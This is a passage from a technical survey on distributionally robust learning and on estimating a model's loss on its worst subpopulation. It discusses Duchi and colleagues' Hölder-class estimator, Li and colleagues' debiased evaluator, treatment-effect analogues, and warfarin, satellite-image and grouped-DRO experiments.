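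The comparison added irrelevant inputs to the regression with noise on one side. With 5,000 examples and between 2 and 50 inputs, the kernel method's performance degraded less as the number of inputs grew, but the Hölder methods had lower excess loss throughout. Switching between Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels made no qualitative difference. With a single input and large samples, both Hölder methods came close to the best achievable worst case, but the kernel method did not.

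Duchi and colleagues trained both Hölder methods with a minimum size of $\alpha=0.15$ and then measured the loss on the worst 5% of the population. They chose the $L^p$ version because only it gave reasonable results in this test. One simulated regression is a narrow basis for the choice, and the bounded Hölder class is better in principle because it approaches the exact worst case as the sample and $L$ both grow, while the $L^p$ version converges to an upper bound that may stay above it.

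### Moving loss between neighbours

The smoothness of $h^*$ depends on its denominator, which is small when few inputs have a risk above $\eta$. The estimator can handle a small denominator, as the case $p=2$ shows. There the denominator $N$ is the root mean square of the excess $(\mu(X)-\eta)_+$, which is also the quantity to estimate. If $\mu$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, $h^*$ changes by at most $L/N$. Let $\epsilon$ be a small constant. If $N\ge\epsilon$, then $h^*$ changes by at most $L/\epsilon$ per unit, so it belongs to the class of functions with that limit. If $N<\epsilon$, then $\epsilon$ is itself an upper bound on $N$ and exceeds it by at most $\epsilon$. In both cases, the larger of $\epsilon$ and the supremum over the class is between $N$ and $N+\epsilon$.

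On a sample, the supremum is a convex problem in the values $h_i=h(X_i)$, with one constraint

$$h_i-h_j\le\frac L\epsilon\,\|X_i-X_j\|$$

for every ordered pair of examples. Taking the dual gives each constraint a non-negative variable $B_{ij}$, and the complete training objective for $p=2$ becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\;\eta,\;B\ge0}\;\eta+\frac1\alpha\max\Bigg\{\epsilon,\;\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\tilde\ell_i-\eta\big)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{L}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|X_i-X_j\|\,B_{ij}\Bigg\},$$

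$$\tilde\ell_i=\ell_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n(B_{ij}-B_{ji}).$$

If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the objective is convex in all the variables together, and Duchi and colleagues minimize it by subgradient descent. For other values of $p$, the square and the square root become a $p$-th power and a $p$-th root, the distance and $L$ acquire the exponent $p-1$, and the floor $\epsilon$ becomes $\epsilon^{q-1}$. (The paper also prints a factor $p-1$ inside the norm. It equals 1 for $p=2$, and the duality between $L^p$ and $L^q$ norms gives no such factor for other $p$.)

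The variables $B_{ij}$ describe a transport plan that moves an amount $B_{ij}/n$ of loss from example $i$ to example $j$, with a penalty per unit proportional to the distance between them. The total loss stays the same, and $\tilde\ell_i$ is the loss that example $i$ has after all the moves. Spreading an isolated high loss over nearby low ones lowers the norm and incurs only a small penalty. A cluster of high losses has no low-loss neighbours close by, so the penalty for spreading it is large and the norm stays high. The procedure thus treats an isolated high loss as label noise and a cluster of them as a hard region of inputs.

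Two examples with losses 1 and 0, with $\eta$ held at 0, show how the penalty on moving loss between examples works. If the inputs are identical, moving half of the loss adds no penalty, both examples end with 0.5, and the norm is 0.5. If the inputs are far apart, any move would add more penalty than it takes off the norm, so no loss moves and the norm is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$, which is the joint value. If $L/\epsilon$ times the distance is 0.5, the best plan moves 0.37 of the loss with a penalty of 0.09, and the norm plus the penalty is 0.61.

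The ratio $L/\epsilon$ therefore controls how much the estimator relies on an individual loss. At $L=0$ there is no penalty for moving loss between examples, so every example ends with the average loss $\bar\ell$. The objective becomes $\eta+\frac1\alpha\max\{\epsilon,\bar\ell-\eta\}$. As long as $\bar\ell\ge\epsilon$, its minimum over $\eta$ is $\bar\ell$ plus a constant, so minimizing over $\theta$ is ERM. As $L$ grows without bound, so does the penalty for moving loss over any positive distance. $B$ then goes to zero, and the objective becomes joint DRO with the same $L^p$ norm. Exact duplicates are an exception, because moving loss between them carries no penalty at any $L$. If some inputs have replicate labels, the estimator therefore averages their losses automatically.

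### How much data the estimator needs

Duchi and colleagues prove a guarantee for the trained model under several assumptions. Losses lie between 0 and $M$, inputs and labels lie in a region of finite diameter, and both the loss and the conditional risk change by at most $L$ per unit of distance for every candidate model. Let $R_p^*$ be the lowest value that any model in the class achieves on the $L^p$ upper bound. With high probability, the trained model's loss on its worst subpopulation of share $\alpha$ or more is then at most

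$$R_p^*+\frac{\epsilon^{q-1}}{\alpha}+\frac{K_\epsilon}{\alpha}\,n^{-\frac{p-1}{d+1}},$$

where $d>1$ is the number of input dimensions and $K_\epsilon$ depends on $\epsilon$, $M$, $L$, $p$, $d$ and the diameter.

The exponent comes from the distance between a sample and the population it was drawn from. A smooth function has nearly the same average over both if every part of the space has a sample point close by. In a space of $d+1$ dimensions ($d$ for the input and one for the label) the gaps between $n$ points shrink only like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. A thousand points spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube amount to two per axis, so a typical "neighbour" is about half the width of the cube away along each axis. Working out the exponent gives the following factors by which the sample must grow to halve the last term:

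| Input dimensions $d$ | $p=2$ | $p=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2,048 | about 4.2 million |
| 50 | about $2\times10^{15}$ | about $5\times10^{30}$ |

The error for ERM and joint DRO usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so it halves with four times the data. The table also shows a tradeoff in choosing $p$. As $p$ falls towards 1, the $L^p$ bound approaches the exact worst case, so $R_p^*$ becomes a better target but harder to estimate.

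These figures hold only for a fixed $\epsilon$, so the middle term, which is $\epsilon/\alpha$ for $p=2$, does not shrink with more data. Lowering $\epsilon$ as the sample grows would shrink it toward zero, but $K_\epsilon$ grows like $1/\epsilon^2$. Balancing the two terms gives an overall rate of $n^{-1/(3(d+1))}$, so in ten dimensions, halving the bound on the total error would take about nine billion times as much data.

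Sample sizes that large would rule the method out for most data sets, yet in simulations it did well with far smaller samples than the rate suggests. Duchi and colleagues offer a second, one-sided bound as an explanation. For a fixed model, and simultaneously for all thresholds $\eta$, the true $L^p$ norm is unlikely to exceed the estimate by more than an error of order $n^{-1/4}$. This rate does not depend on the dimension, and it means that sixteen times as much data halves the error.

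It is easier to show that the estimate is not far below the truth than to show that it is not far above. The estimate is the highest value over the whole class of functions, so it is at least as high as the value at the single function $h^*$. A sample average of one fixed function approaches its expectation at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions, so the estimate cannot fall far below the truth. For $p=2$, the sampling error is of order $1/(\epsilon\sqrt n)$, and setting it equal to the floor $\epsilon$ gives $n^{-1/4}$. Showing that the estimate is not far above the truth requires ruling out that some other function in the class fits the noise, and in many dimensions there are many such functions.

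In practice, the estimate is conservative. When the inputs are sparse, examples have no close neighbours to average with, and the estimate rises towards the joint worst case. The modeller then loses the benefit of the inputs-only restriction but keeps an upper bound. Duchi and colleagues conjecture that this explains the good results. The one-sided bound does not directly show how close the trained model is to the best model. Duchi and colleagues state the bound for a fixed $\theta$ and remark that a version for all $\theta$ at once follows in a similar way.

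### Choosing the settings

A modeller has to set the minimum size $\alpha$, the ratio $L/\epsilon$ and the exponent $p$. Duchi and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 in their experiments. They chose $p = 2$ after simulations in which performance fell as $p$ approached 1.

The ratio $L/\epsilon$ is harder to choose because the smoothness of the conditional risk is unknown and differs between models. Choosing the $L$ that gives the lowest training objective does not work either. Raising $L$ enlarges the adversary's class, so for any model the objective rises or stays the same, and this rule would always lead back to $L=0$, which is ERM. If $L$ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, because the class may not contain $h^*$ and the estimate may then fall below the true worst case.

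Duchi and colleagues recommend choosing the ratio on held-out data. But scoring a model by its worst subpopulation requires its conditional risk, which single labels do not reveal. In their simulations, they generated 100 labels for each of 1,000 held-out inputs. For a data set of word pairs, they used several people's ratings of the same pair. For a wine-quality task without replicate labels, they reported results for ratios from 0.1 to 300. A developer with one label per input needs another way to estimate a finished model's worst case, such as regressing its held-out losses on the inputs. A less demanding option is to collect replicate labels for the held-out set alone.

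No setting of $L/\epsilon$ helps with networks that fit every training label, because they leave no loss to move between neighbours.

### The cost of $n^2$ variables, and ways around it

The matrix $B$ has an entry for every ordered pair of examples. With 5,000 examples, that is 25 million variables, which fit in a laptop's memory. With 100,000 examples, $B$ has 10 billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and with a million examples it takes up 8 terabytes. Each example's adjusted loss in the objective also depends on a whole row and column of $B$, which makes it awkward to train in small batches, as is now standard.

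The dual needs fewer variables if loss may move only between an example and its nearest neighbours. With 20 neighbours each, 100,000 examples need 2 million variables, because all other entries of $B$ are zero. The result is still an upper bound, since removing options from a minimization can only raise its value, but it is somewhat more pessimistic and closer to joint DRO. With a single input variable and $p=2$, the restriction does not change the bound, because limits on the change in $h$ between adjacent points imply the limits for all other pairs.

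Another option, available when the modeller has unlabelled inputs from the target population, is to use weights that do not depend on the losses. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* includes a version that computes its weights from the densities of the training and target inputs. The paper's finite-sample guarantees apply to these weights, provided the density ratio is bounded above. The guarantees do not extend to the paper's min-max estimator, whose weights do depend on the losses, and the algorithm used in its application is an exploratory approximation to that estimator.

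The single-label problem is more severe in the choice of medical treatments or welfare programmes, where each person shows one outcome, either with the treatment or without it. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, studies rules $\pi(x)\in\{0,1\}$ that decide who gets a treatment. If $\tau(x)$ is the average effect of the treatment on people with characteristics $x$, the aim is

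$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q_X:\,D_f(Q_X\|P_X)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_X}\big[(2\pi(X)-1)\,\tau(X)\big],$$

so only the mix of people may shift. The method splits the data in three. One part serves to fit a model $\hat m(x,w)$ of the outcome under treatment status $w$, and another to fit the probability $\hat e(x)$ of receiving the treatment. Each person $i$ in the remaining part, with treatment status $W_i$ and outcome $Y_i$, then gets a score

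$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat m(X_i,1)-\hat m(X_i,0)+\frac{W_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)(1-\hat e(X_i))}\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i,W_i)\big).$$

The adversary needs only one weight per person, not a matrix of pairs. Mandal reports that the regret of the learned rule shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the errors of the two fitted models. The rate depends on the dimension of the class of rules, not on the number of input variables.

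However, the last part of the score contains the person's own random outcome, and the adversary in the sample problem can reweight the scores person by person. Suppose the treatment raises everyone's outcome by 0.1, a coin decides who gets it, and each outcome also contains noise of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal chance. If both fitted models are exact, the scores are 1.1 for half of the people and $-0.9$ for the other half. The rule that treats everyone has a worst case of 0.1 over subpopulations of at least 20%, since the effect is the same for all. The sample problem gives $-0.9$, even with more data, which is another form of the gap between marginal and joint DRO. The sample problem still ranks treating everyone above treating no one here, but noise that differs between people could change a ranking, so the claimed rate needs an argument that this does not happen.

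Mandal also proposes a different algorithm that splits the sample again to correct a bias in the dual problem. Its regret shrinks faster, at a rate between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$, if few people have a treatment effect close to zero. The result covers Kullback-Leibler and $\chi^2$ balls but not CVaR.

A version for $k$ predefined groups is less affected by noise, because the adversary assigns one weight to each group and the noise averages out within the group. Its statistical error is of order $\sqrt{k\log k/n}$, up to further logarithmic factors. For ten groups and 10,000 people, this expression is about 0.05, regardless of the number of input variables.

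## How can the worst subpopulation of a finished model be measured?

A finished model has a fixed conditional risk function, which an evaluator can estimate by ordinary regression. During training, that function changes with every parameter update. Evaluation also works for a network that fits its training data perfectly, because such a network still makes errors on held-out cases. Li and colleagues study only how badly a given model does on its worst subpopulation. Their method needs the model's loss on each held-out case and that case's core attributes $Z$, but not the model's weights, so an outside reviewer could apply it to someone else's model.

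### From losses to a worst case

Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on held-out case $i$ and $\mu(z)$ for the expected loss given $Z=z$. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the held-out data into $K$ folds of equal size.
2. Set fold $k$ aside. On the other folds, fit a regression $\hat\mu_k$ that predicts the loss from $Z$ by least squares. Any machine-learning method will do.
3. On the same other folds, estimate the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile $\hat q_k$ of the fitted values. Give weight $\hat\tau_k(z)=1/\alpha$ to every $z$ with $\hat\mu_k(z)\ge\hat q_k$ and weight 0 to the rest.
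4. On the $n_k$ cases in fold $k$, compute

$$\hat\omega_k=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n_k}\sum_{i}\big(\hat\mu_k(Z_i)-\eta\big)_+\Big\}+\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i}\hat\tau_k(Z_i)\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu_k(Z_i)\big).$$

5. Repeat for every fold and average the $K$ results.

The minimum over $\eta$ is the CVaR of the fitted values. On its own it is a poor estimate, because every error in the regression carries over to it. In the earlier example, the four types of patient have error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the regression pulls each rate halfway towards the average of 0.23, the two groups of older patients have fitted rates of 0.365 and 0.565. The CVaR of the fitted values at $\alpha=0.2$ is then 0.415, but the true worst case is 0.60. The second sum corrects this by comparing the actual losses with the fitted rates in the group with positive weight. Here the losses exceed the fitted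 rates by 0.185 on average, so the corrected estimate is $0.415+0.185=0.60$.

The correction works so well because the regression ranks the patients correctly. If the threshold marks exactly the top $\alpha$ fraction of fold $k$, the fitted values cancel, and $\hat\omega_k$ is the average observed loss of the marked cases. A regression with the wrong scale then gives the same estimate, as long as the order is right.

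The folds keep label noise out of the selection, because the regression that marks a case is fitted to other cases and so doesn't depend on that case's own label. In the example where one label in ten is wrong at random, any group the regression marks has an expected error rate of 0.1, which is the correct worst case.

A regression that ranks the cases wrongly makes the estimate too low. Suppose it marks older patients at hospital B and half of the younger patients there, but misses the older patients at hospital A. The estimate is then $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.2=0.375$. If the regression finds no pattern and marks cases at random, the estimate is the average loss. Apart from sampling noise, the estimate cannot exceed the loss of the worst subpopulation, because the marked group is itself a subpopulation of the required size. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the model is robust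 or that the regression failed to find its weak spots.

### How accurate the estimate is

Li and colleagues prove that the error of the final estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and is approximately normal in large samples, even though the regression may converge more slowly. Their main conditions are:

- The variance of the loss around its conditional mean has an upper limit.
- The largest error of $\hat\mu_k$ at any $z$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$, and so does the error of the estimated threshold.
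- The values of $\mu(Z)$ have a positive, bounded density at the threshold, and so do those of functions close to $\mu$.

A short calculation shows why a regression that converges more slowly is good enough. If the fitted risk is off by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the regression can put a case on the wrong side of the threshold only if its true risk lies within about $2\varepsilon$ of the threshold. With a bounded density, the share of such cases is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and each one changes the total by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the resulting error is of order $\varepsilon^2/\alpha$. If $\varepsilon=n^{-1/3}$ and $n=10{,}000$, then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.046 and its square about 0.002, well below the sampling noise of order $1/\sqrt n=0.01$. By this reasoning, a rate slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$ would be enough, so the theorem's condition is stricter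 than necessary. But the condition applies to the largest error at any $z$, which is harder to control than the average error that regression methods minimize.

The density condition fails if $Z$ takes only a few values, as with the four patient types. An evaluator can then average the losses of each type directly, without a regression.

The large-sample variance of the estimate is $\sigma_\alpha^2/n$ with

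$$\sigma_\alpha^2=\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\mathrm{Var}\big((\mu(Z)-q)_+\big)+\mathrm{Var}\big(\tau(Z)(\ell-\mu(Z))\big),$$

where $q$ is the true threshold and $\tau$ the true worst-case weight. An evaluator can estimate both terms from the data and report a 95% confidence interval of $1.96\,\hat\sigma_\alpha/\sqrt n$ on either side. The factor $1/\alpha^2$ exaggerates the difficulty, since only a share $\alpha$ of the cases contributes to either variance. If the losses in the tail stay about as variable as $\alpha$ falls, $\sigma_\alpha^2$ grows like $1/\alpha$, and the precision is roughly that of an average over $\alpha n$ cases. With 10,000 cases, $\alpha=0.05$ and an error rate near one half throughout the worst group, the standard error is about 0.022.

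Li and colleagues tested in a simulation whether their estimates converge. A fixed classifier took five normally distributed inputs, and the labeling rule flipped for the 5% of cases with the highest first input. With that input as $Z$ and $\alpha=0.3$, they used boosted regression trees to estimate the worst case on samples of 1,000 to 256,000 cases, 40 times at each size. The estimates approached the true value of 0.647 as the samples grew.

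The normal approximation says nothing about any particular sample size. For losses between 0 and $B$, Li and colleagues also prove a bound that holds in finite samples, with probability at least $1-3\delta$ for each fold:

$$\big|W_\alpha-\hat\omega_k\big|\le\frac{2}{\alpha}\Bigg(\sqrt{\big[\Delta(\hat\mu_k)-\Delta(\bar\mu)\big]_+}+\|\bar\mu-\mu\|_{L^2}+CB\Big(\frac{2K\log(2/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\Bigg).$$

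Here $\Delta$ is a regression's mean squared error on the held-out fold, $\bar\mu$ is the best regression function in the chosen class, and $C$ is a constant. The first term measures how far the fitted regression falls short of the best one out of sample, and the second measures how far the best one is from the truth. Li and colleagues call the bound "dimension-free" because the number of attributes in $Z$ does not appear in it. Many attributes still make the regression harder, and this difficulty shows up in the first two terms.

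The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the bound loose when $\alpha$ is small. If the fitted regression's mean squared error is 0.0025 above the best possible, the first term is 0.05. Multiplied by $2/\alpha$, it adds 0.2 to the bound at $\alpha=0.5$ and 2 at $\alpha=0.05$, which makes the bound useless for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. The first term also contains the unknown $\bar\mu$. Li and colleagues suggest replacing $\Delta(\bar\mu)$ with the lowest error that any function in the class achieves on the held-out fold. For a large neural network this error can be zero, and the term then includes all of the label noise, which does not shrink with more data.

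Another of their bounds uses the complexity of the regression class instead of the regression's measured error. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, for simple classes, but it is too loose for deep networks. It also has a factor of $1/\alpha$.

### A dispute about debiasing

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) proposes a similar estimator for a broader class of shifts. The evaluator chooses some variables whose distribution must stay fixed and others whose conditional distribution given the fixed ones may change. For a diagnostic model, the mix of patients could stay the same while doctors' habits in ordering a blood test change. The threshold $\eta$ becomes a function of the fixed variables, and the adversary must take the same share $\alpha$ of cases at each of their values. (Subbaswamy and colleagues write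 $1-\alpha$ for this share.) If no variables are fixed and all of $Z$ may change, this is the problem that Li and colleagues solve.

In that case the two estimators differ only in how they set the threshold $\eta$. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate it on the other folds and insert it into the CVaR formula, whereas Li and colleagues minimize the formula over $\eta$ again on fold $k$. Both add the same correction for the regression's error.

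Li and colleagues object that this difference invalidates the theory. Debiasing, as statisticians call such a correction, relies on Neyman orthogonality, which means that small errors in the fitted ingredients do not change the expected value of the estimate to first order. When the threshold is a separate ingredient, this must hold for errors in the threshold too. According to Li and colleagues, the proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues is wrong on this point because it applies Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of an optimal value, to an expression that contains no optimization. They conclude that the estimator does not appear to be debiased. The paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues predates this objection and so does not answer it.

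The objection to the proof seems fair, but the estimator may well have the claimed property. Differentiating the CVaR formula with respect to $\eta$ gives $1-P(\mu(Z)>\eta)/\alpha$, which is zero at the true threshold if $\mu(Z)$ has no probability mass there. A small error in the threshold therefore has no first-order effect. A small error in $\mu$ also has no first-order effect, because the resulting changes in the CVaR term and the correction cancel. The same calculation works at each value of the fixed variables. When nothing is fixed, the two estimators differ by the amount by which the formula at the inserted threshold exceeds its minimum on the fold. The formula is almost flat near its minimum, so a threshold error of order $n^{-1/3}$ produces a gap of order $n^{-2/3}$, which is negligible next to $1/\sqrt n$.

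Subbaswamy and colleagues compared an estimate with a real shift, which is rarely possible. They trained a model to diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on data from a hospital with 278,947 emergency visits, and evaluated it on 10,000 held-out patients. Doctors there ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients, while doctors at a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. The worst subpopulation with a 23% ordering rate made up 39% of the evaluation sample. The model was less accurate at the second hospital than at the first. Its accuracy there was roughly equal to the estimated worst case for that 39% and well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

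This is one shift at one hospital, and a real shift may not be as bad as the worst one of its size. The researchers also knew the second hospital's ordering rate when they chose the 39%. Because they held disease status fixed, the distribution of labels given the inputs could change, so the study covers more than input-only shifts.

### The worst-affected group in a medical or social study

The correction came from research on treatment effects. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, study how well the finding of an experiment or survey holds up if the population changes. In place of the conditional risk they use $\tau(x)$, the average effect of a treatment on people with characteristics $x$, and they estimate the average effect in the worst subpopulation of share $\alpha$ or more. (The symbol $\tau$ now stands for an effect, so write $\hat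 h$ for the estimated worst-case weights.) In the notation of Mandal's scores for treatment rules, the correction for person $i$ is

$$\hat h(X_i)\,\frac{W_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)(1-\hat e(X_i))}\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i,W_i)\big).$$

These weights depend only on the effect predicted by a model fitted to other people, whereas Mandal's adversary can respond to each person's noisy score. Accuracy of $1/\sqrt n$ requires conditions like those for a model's loss, plus the assumptions needed to estimate the average effect, such as no unobserved influences on both treatment and outcome. Jeong and Namkoong also prove that no regular estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than theirs, even when each person's probability of treatment is known. Researchers can use this result to calculate how many participants a trial needs for a conclusion that holds in every group above a given size.

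An average can hide a great deal. If a harmful effect has a positive sign and $\tau(X)$ is normal with mean $-0.1$ and standard deviation 1, the treatment helps on average, but the mean effect on the worst 90% of people is about $+0.095$. (The paper gives 0.184, which would correspond to a mean of $-0.01$.)

One of their studies asked whether Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, led to more visits to doctors. Among 82,993 survey observations from 2009, the average effect was positive and significant at the 99% level, but the effect was not significant for the worst subpopulation of 80%. In the survey years that followed, the average effect also lost significance, as groups with larger effects became a smaller part of the population. The study is observational, and losing significance does not show that there was no effect. In a randomized survey with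 20,783 responses, the finding that people object more to spending on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor" held for subpopulations as small as 20%. The fitted effects for particular kinds of respondent differed by up to a factor of 25 between regression methods, while the worst-case estimates hardly changed.

People with the same $X$ can still respond differently to a treatment. When higher values are better, *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) shows that the worst average effect over groups defined by $X$ is an upper bound on the average effect among the individually worst-affected share $\alpha$. The gap between the two resembles the one between marginal and joint DRO, except that a model's loss on a single case can be observed, while an individual's treatment effect cannot, because nobody sees the same person both with and without treatment. Kallus bounds the gap by $1/(2\alpha)$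 times the average standard deviation of individual effects among people with the same $X$.

His estimates of the upper limit remain valid limits even if the fitted effects are wrong, because a wrong ranking can only make the worst-affected group look better off. A researcher can therefore use them to prove harm, since a negative limit means that some group of that size is harmed. They are less useful for certifying that a model is safe, because the same kind of error makes the model look better than it is.

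### Choosing the size, or solving for it

Li and colleagues suggest choosing the minimum size $\alpha$ by using a known group as a proxy. In the warfarin data, they want good predictions for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest such group makes up 5% of patients, so they set $\alpha=0.05$. Jeong and Namkoong add that $\alpha$ should be smaller when a study's sample is less representative, and that the amount of data limits how small it can be. With 1,000 held-out cases and $\alpha=0.01$, the estimate would be based on about ten cases.

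An evaluator who cannot settle on a size can fix the highest acceptable loss $\bar\ell$ instead and compute

$$\alpha^*=\inf\{\alpha:W_\alpha\le\bar\ell\}.$$

Li and colleagues call $\alpha^*$ a certificate of robustness. Every subpopulation larger than $\alpha^*$ has an acceptable loss, so a smaller $\alpha^*$ means a more robust model. Since $W_\alpha$ never rises as $\alpha$ grows, bisection finds $\alpha^*$. With the four patient types and an acceptable error rate of 0.5, the worst-case error rate is $0.2+0.08/\alpha$ for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.5, so $\alpha^*$ is about 0.27.

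Li and colleagues estimate $\alpha^*$ from the CVaR of the fitted values, without the correction. They prove convergence guarantees for this estimator, but in a finite sample, a regression that pulls its predictions towards their average can make the certificate far too favourable. If the regression again pulls the four error rates halfway towards their average, the estimated $\alpha^*$ is about 0.07 instead of 0.27. Computing the corrected estimate at the chosen $\alpha^*$ would reveal the error.

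*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) looks for the smallest shift in the distribution of participants' characteristics that would make an experiment's claim about the average treatment effect false. Suppose a treatment raises the outcome by 0.3 for 70% of participants and lowers it by 0.2 for the other 30%. The average effect of 0.15 falls to zero when the second group makes up 60% of the population. The worst half of the original participants has this same mix, since it contains the whole second group and another 20% of participants from the first, so $\alpha^*=0.5$. With only two groups, both methods find the same population, but this one reports how far that population is from the experiment's, while $\alpha^*$ is the share of the experiment's population it makes up.

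### Four models for warfarin doses

The warfarin study compared linear regression, ridge regression (which adds a penalty on large coefficients), boosted trees and random forests on 4,788 patients. Earlier research had found that linear regression predicts doses at least as well as more complicated methods on average. Li and colleagues tested whether this also holds for the worst subpopulations. The outcome was the square root of the dose, the loss was the squared error, and $Z$ contained all demographic, genetic and clinical variables.

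Linear regression closely matched the other three models at every subpopulation size down to $\alpha=0.05$. For all four, the loss on the worst 5% was much higher than the average loss, up to six times as high. The comparison supports choosing the simplest model but also shows that none of the four is reliable for every kind of patient.

The factor of six does not measure how much a better model could gain. If some kinds of patient are harder to predict, they will end up in the worst 5% for every model, which could also explain why the four curves are so close. The worst 5% is also only about 240 people. The error bars show variation over 50 random runs on the same data, so they leave out much of the uncertainty about new patients.

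### Satellite images from later years

In the satellite study, Li and colleagues could check their estimates against later data. From FMoW-WILDS, a benchmark for changes over time and place, they used 76,863 images from 2003 to 2013 for training, 11,483 others from the same years for evaluation, and 22,108 from 2016 to 2018 as a stand-in for the future. Three of the four classifiers started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs: a DenseNet trained by ERM, a DenseNet trained by invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes features whose best classifier differs between environments, and a DPN-68. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, was a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs.

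All four models had 59% to 61% accuracy on the older images. The IRM model had the lowest average cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With all metadata as $Z$, CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, by a margin that widened as $\alpha$ fell.

| Model | Accuracy, older images | Loss, older images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa, 2016–2018 |
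|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate of the four models, both overall and in Africa, the region where every model did worst. A developer choosing by average loss would have picked the IRM model, which had the lowest overall accuracy on the later images. Its overall loss on those images was only slightly higher than CLIP WiSE-FT's, but the difference was larger in Africa, which is the kind of gap a worst-case measure should reveal.

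The evidence is one correct choice among four models. The chosen model was also pre-trained on a much larger dataset than the others, and earlier work had already found that CLIP models cope well with changes in the data, including on this benchmark. The study therefore does not show how often the worst-case estimate would pick the right model among candidates with similar pre-training. The newest of the four dates from 2021, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models that developers now deploy.

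## Does it matter whether the subpopulations are known, inferred or left unobserved?

A modeller who has a list of groups can let the adversary change only the groups' weights. Without a list, she can use an algorithm to find groups in the data or guard against every subpopulation above a minimum size. The less she knows about the groups, the larger the set of distributions she has to guard against.

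| Groups | What the modeller supplies | What the adversary may change |
|---|---|---|
| On a list | The group of every training example | One weight per group |
| Inferred | A procedure that finds groups, such as clustering | One weight per inferred group |
| Unobserved | A minimum size $\alpha$ | The weight of every input, up to $1/\alpha$ |

### Groups on a list

Hu and colleagues tested their grouped set on eight public data sets, using the class labels as groups. On four of these, they also merged the classes into broader ones and used the original classes as sub-categories. They trained linear classifiers with ERM, joint DRO and the grouped set, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

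They bounded the shift by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.5. If group $s$ has average loss $R_s$, the worst-case weight on that group is proportional to $\exp(R_s/\gamma)$, and a one-dimensional search finds the $\gamma$ at which the divergence reaches 0.5. This bound lets a group with a 10% share grow to about half of the population.

| Groups | Data set | Average error, ERM | Average error, grouped | Worst-case error, ERM | Worst-case error, joint DRO | Worst-case error, grouped |
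|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | blood | 22.4% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Classes | adult | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Classes | fourclass | 24.0% | 27.2% | 36.9% | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| Classes | phishing | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Classes | 20news | 28.9% | 34.7% | 44.1% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Classes | satimage | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| Classes | letter | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
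| Classes | mnist | 10.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| Sub-categories | 20news | 19.0% | 23.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Sub-categories | satimage | 36.4% | 40.7% | 62.1% | 66.2% | 50.5% |
| Sub-categories | letter | 17.5% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |
| Sub-categories | mnist | 13.3% | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 19.9% |

The grouped set gave a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Joint DRO did so in only two, which fits the finding that the joint criterion follows the average error. The grouped set usually raised the average error. With the letters as sub-categories, the average error almost doubled, while the worst-case error fell by nine points. On the satellite data with class groups, the average error rose by seven points and the worst-case error did not improve.

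Hu and colleagues measured the worst case with the same groups, divergence and budget that they had used in training. Their experiments therefore show that robustness to a specified shift carries over to held-out data, but not that real shifts follow the chosen groups.

### Protecting the worst single group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, dropped the budget, so that any mixture of the groups is possible. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst case is the loss of a single group:

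$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big].$$

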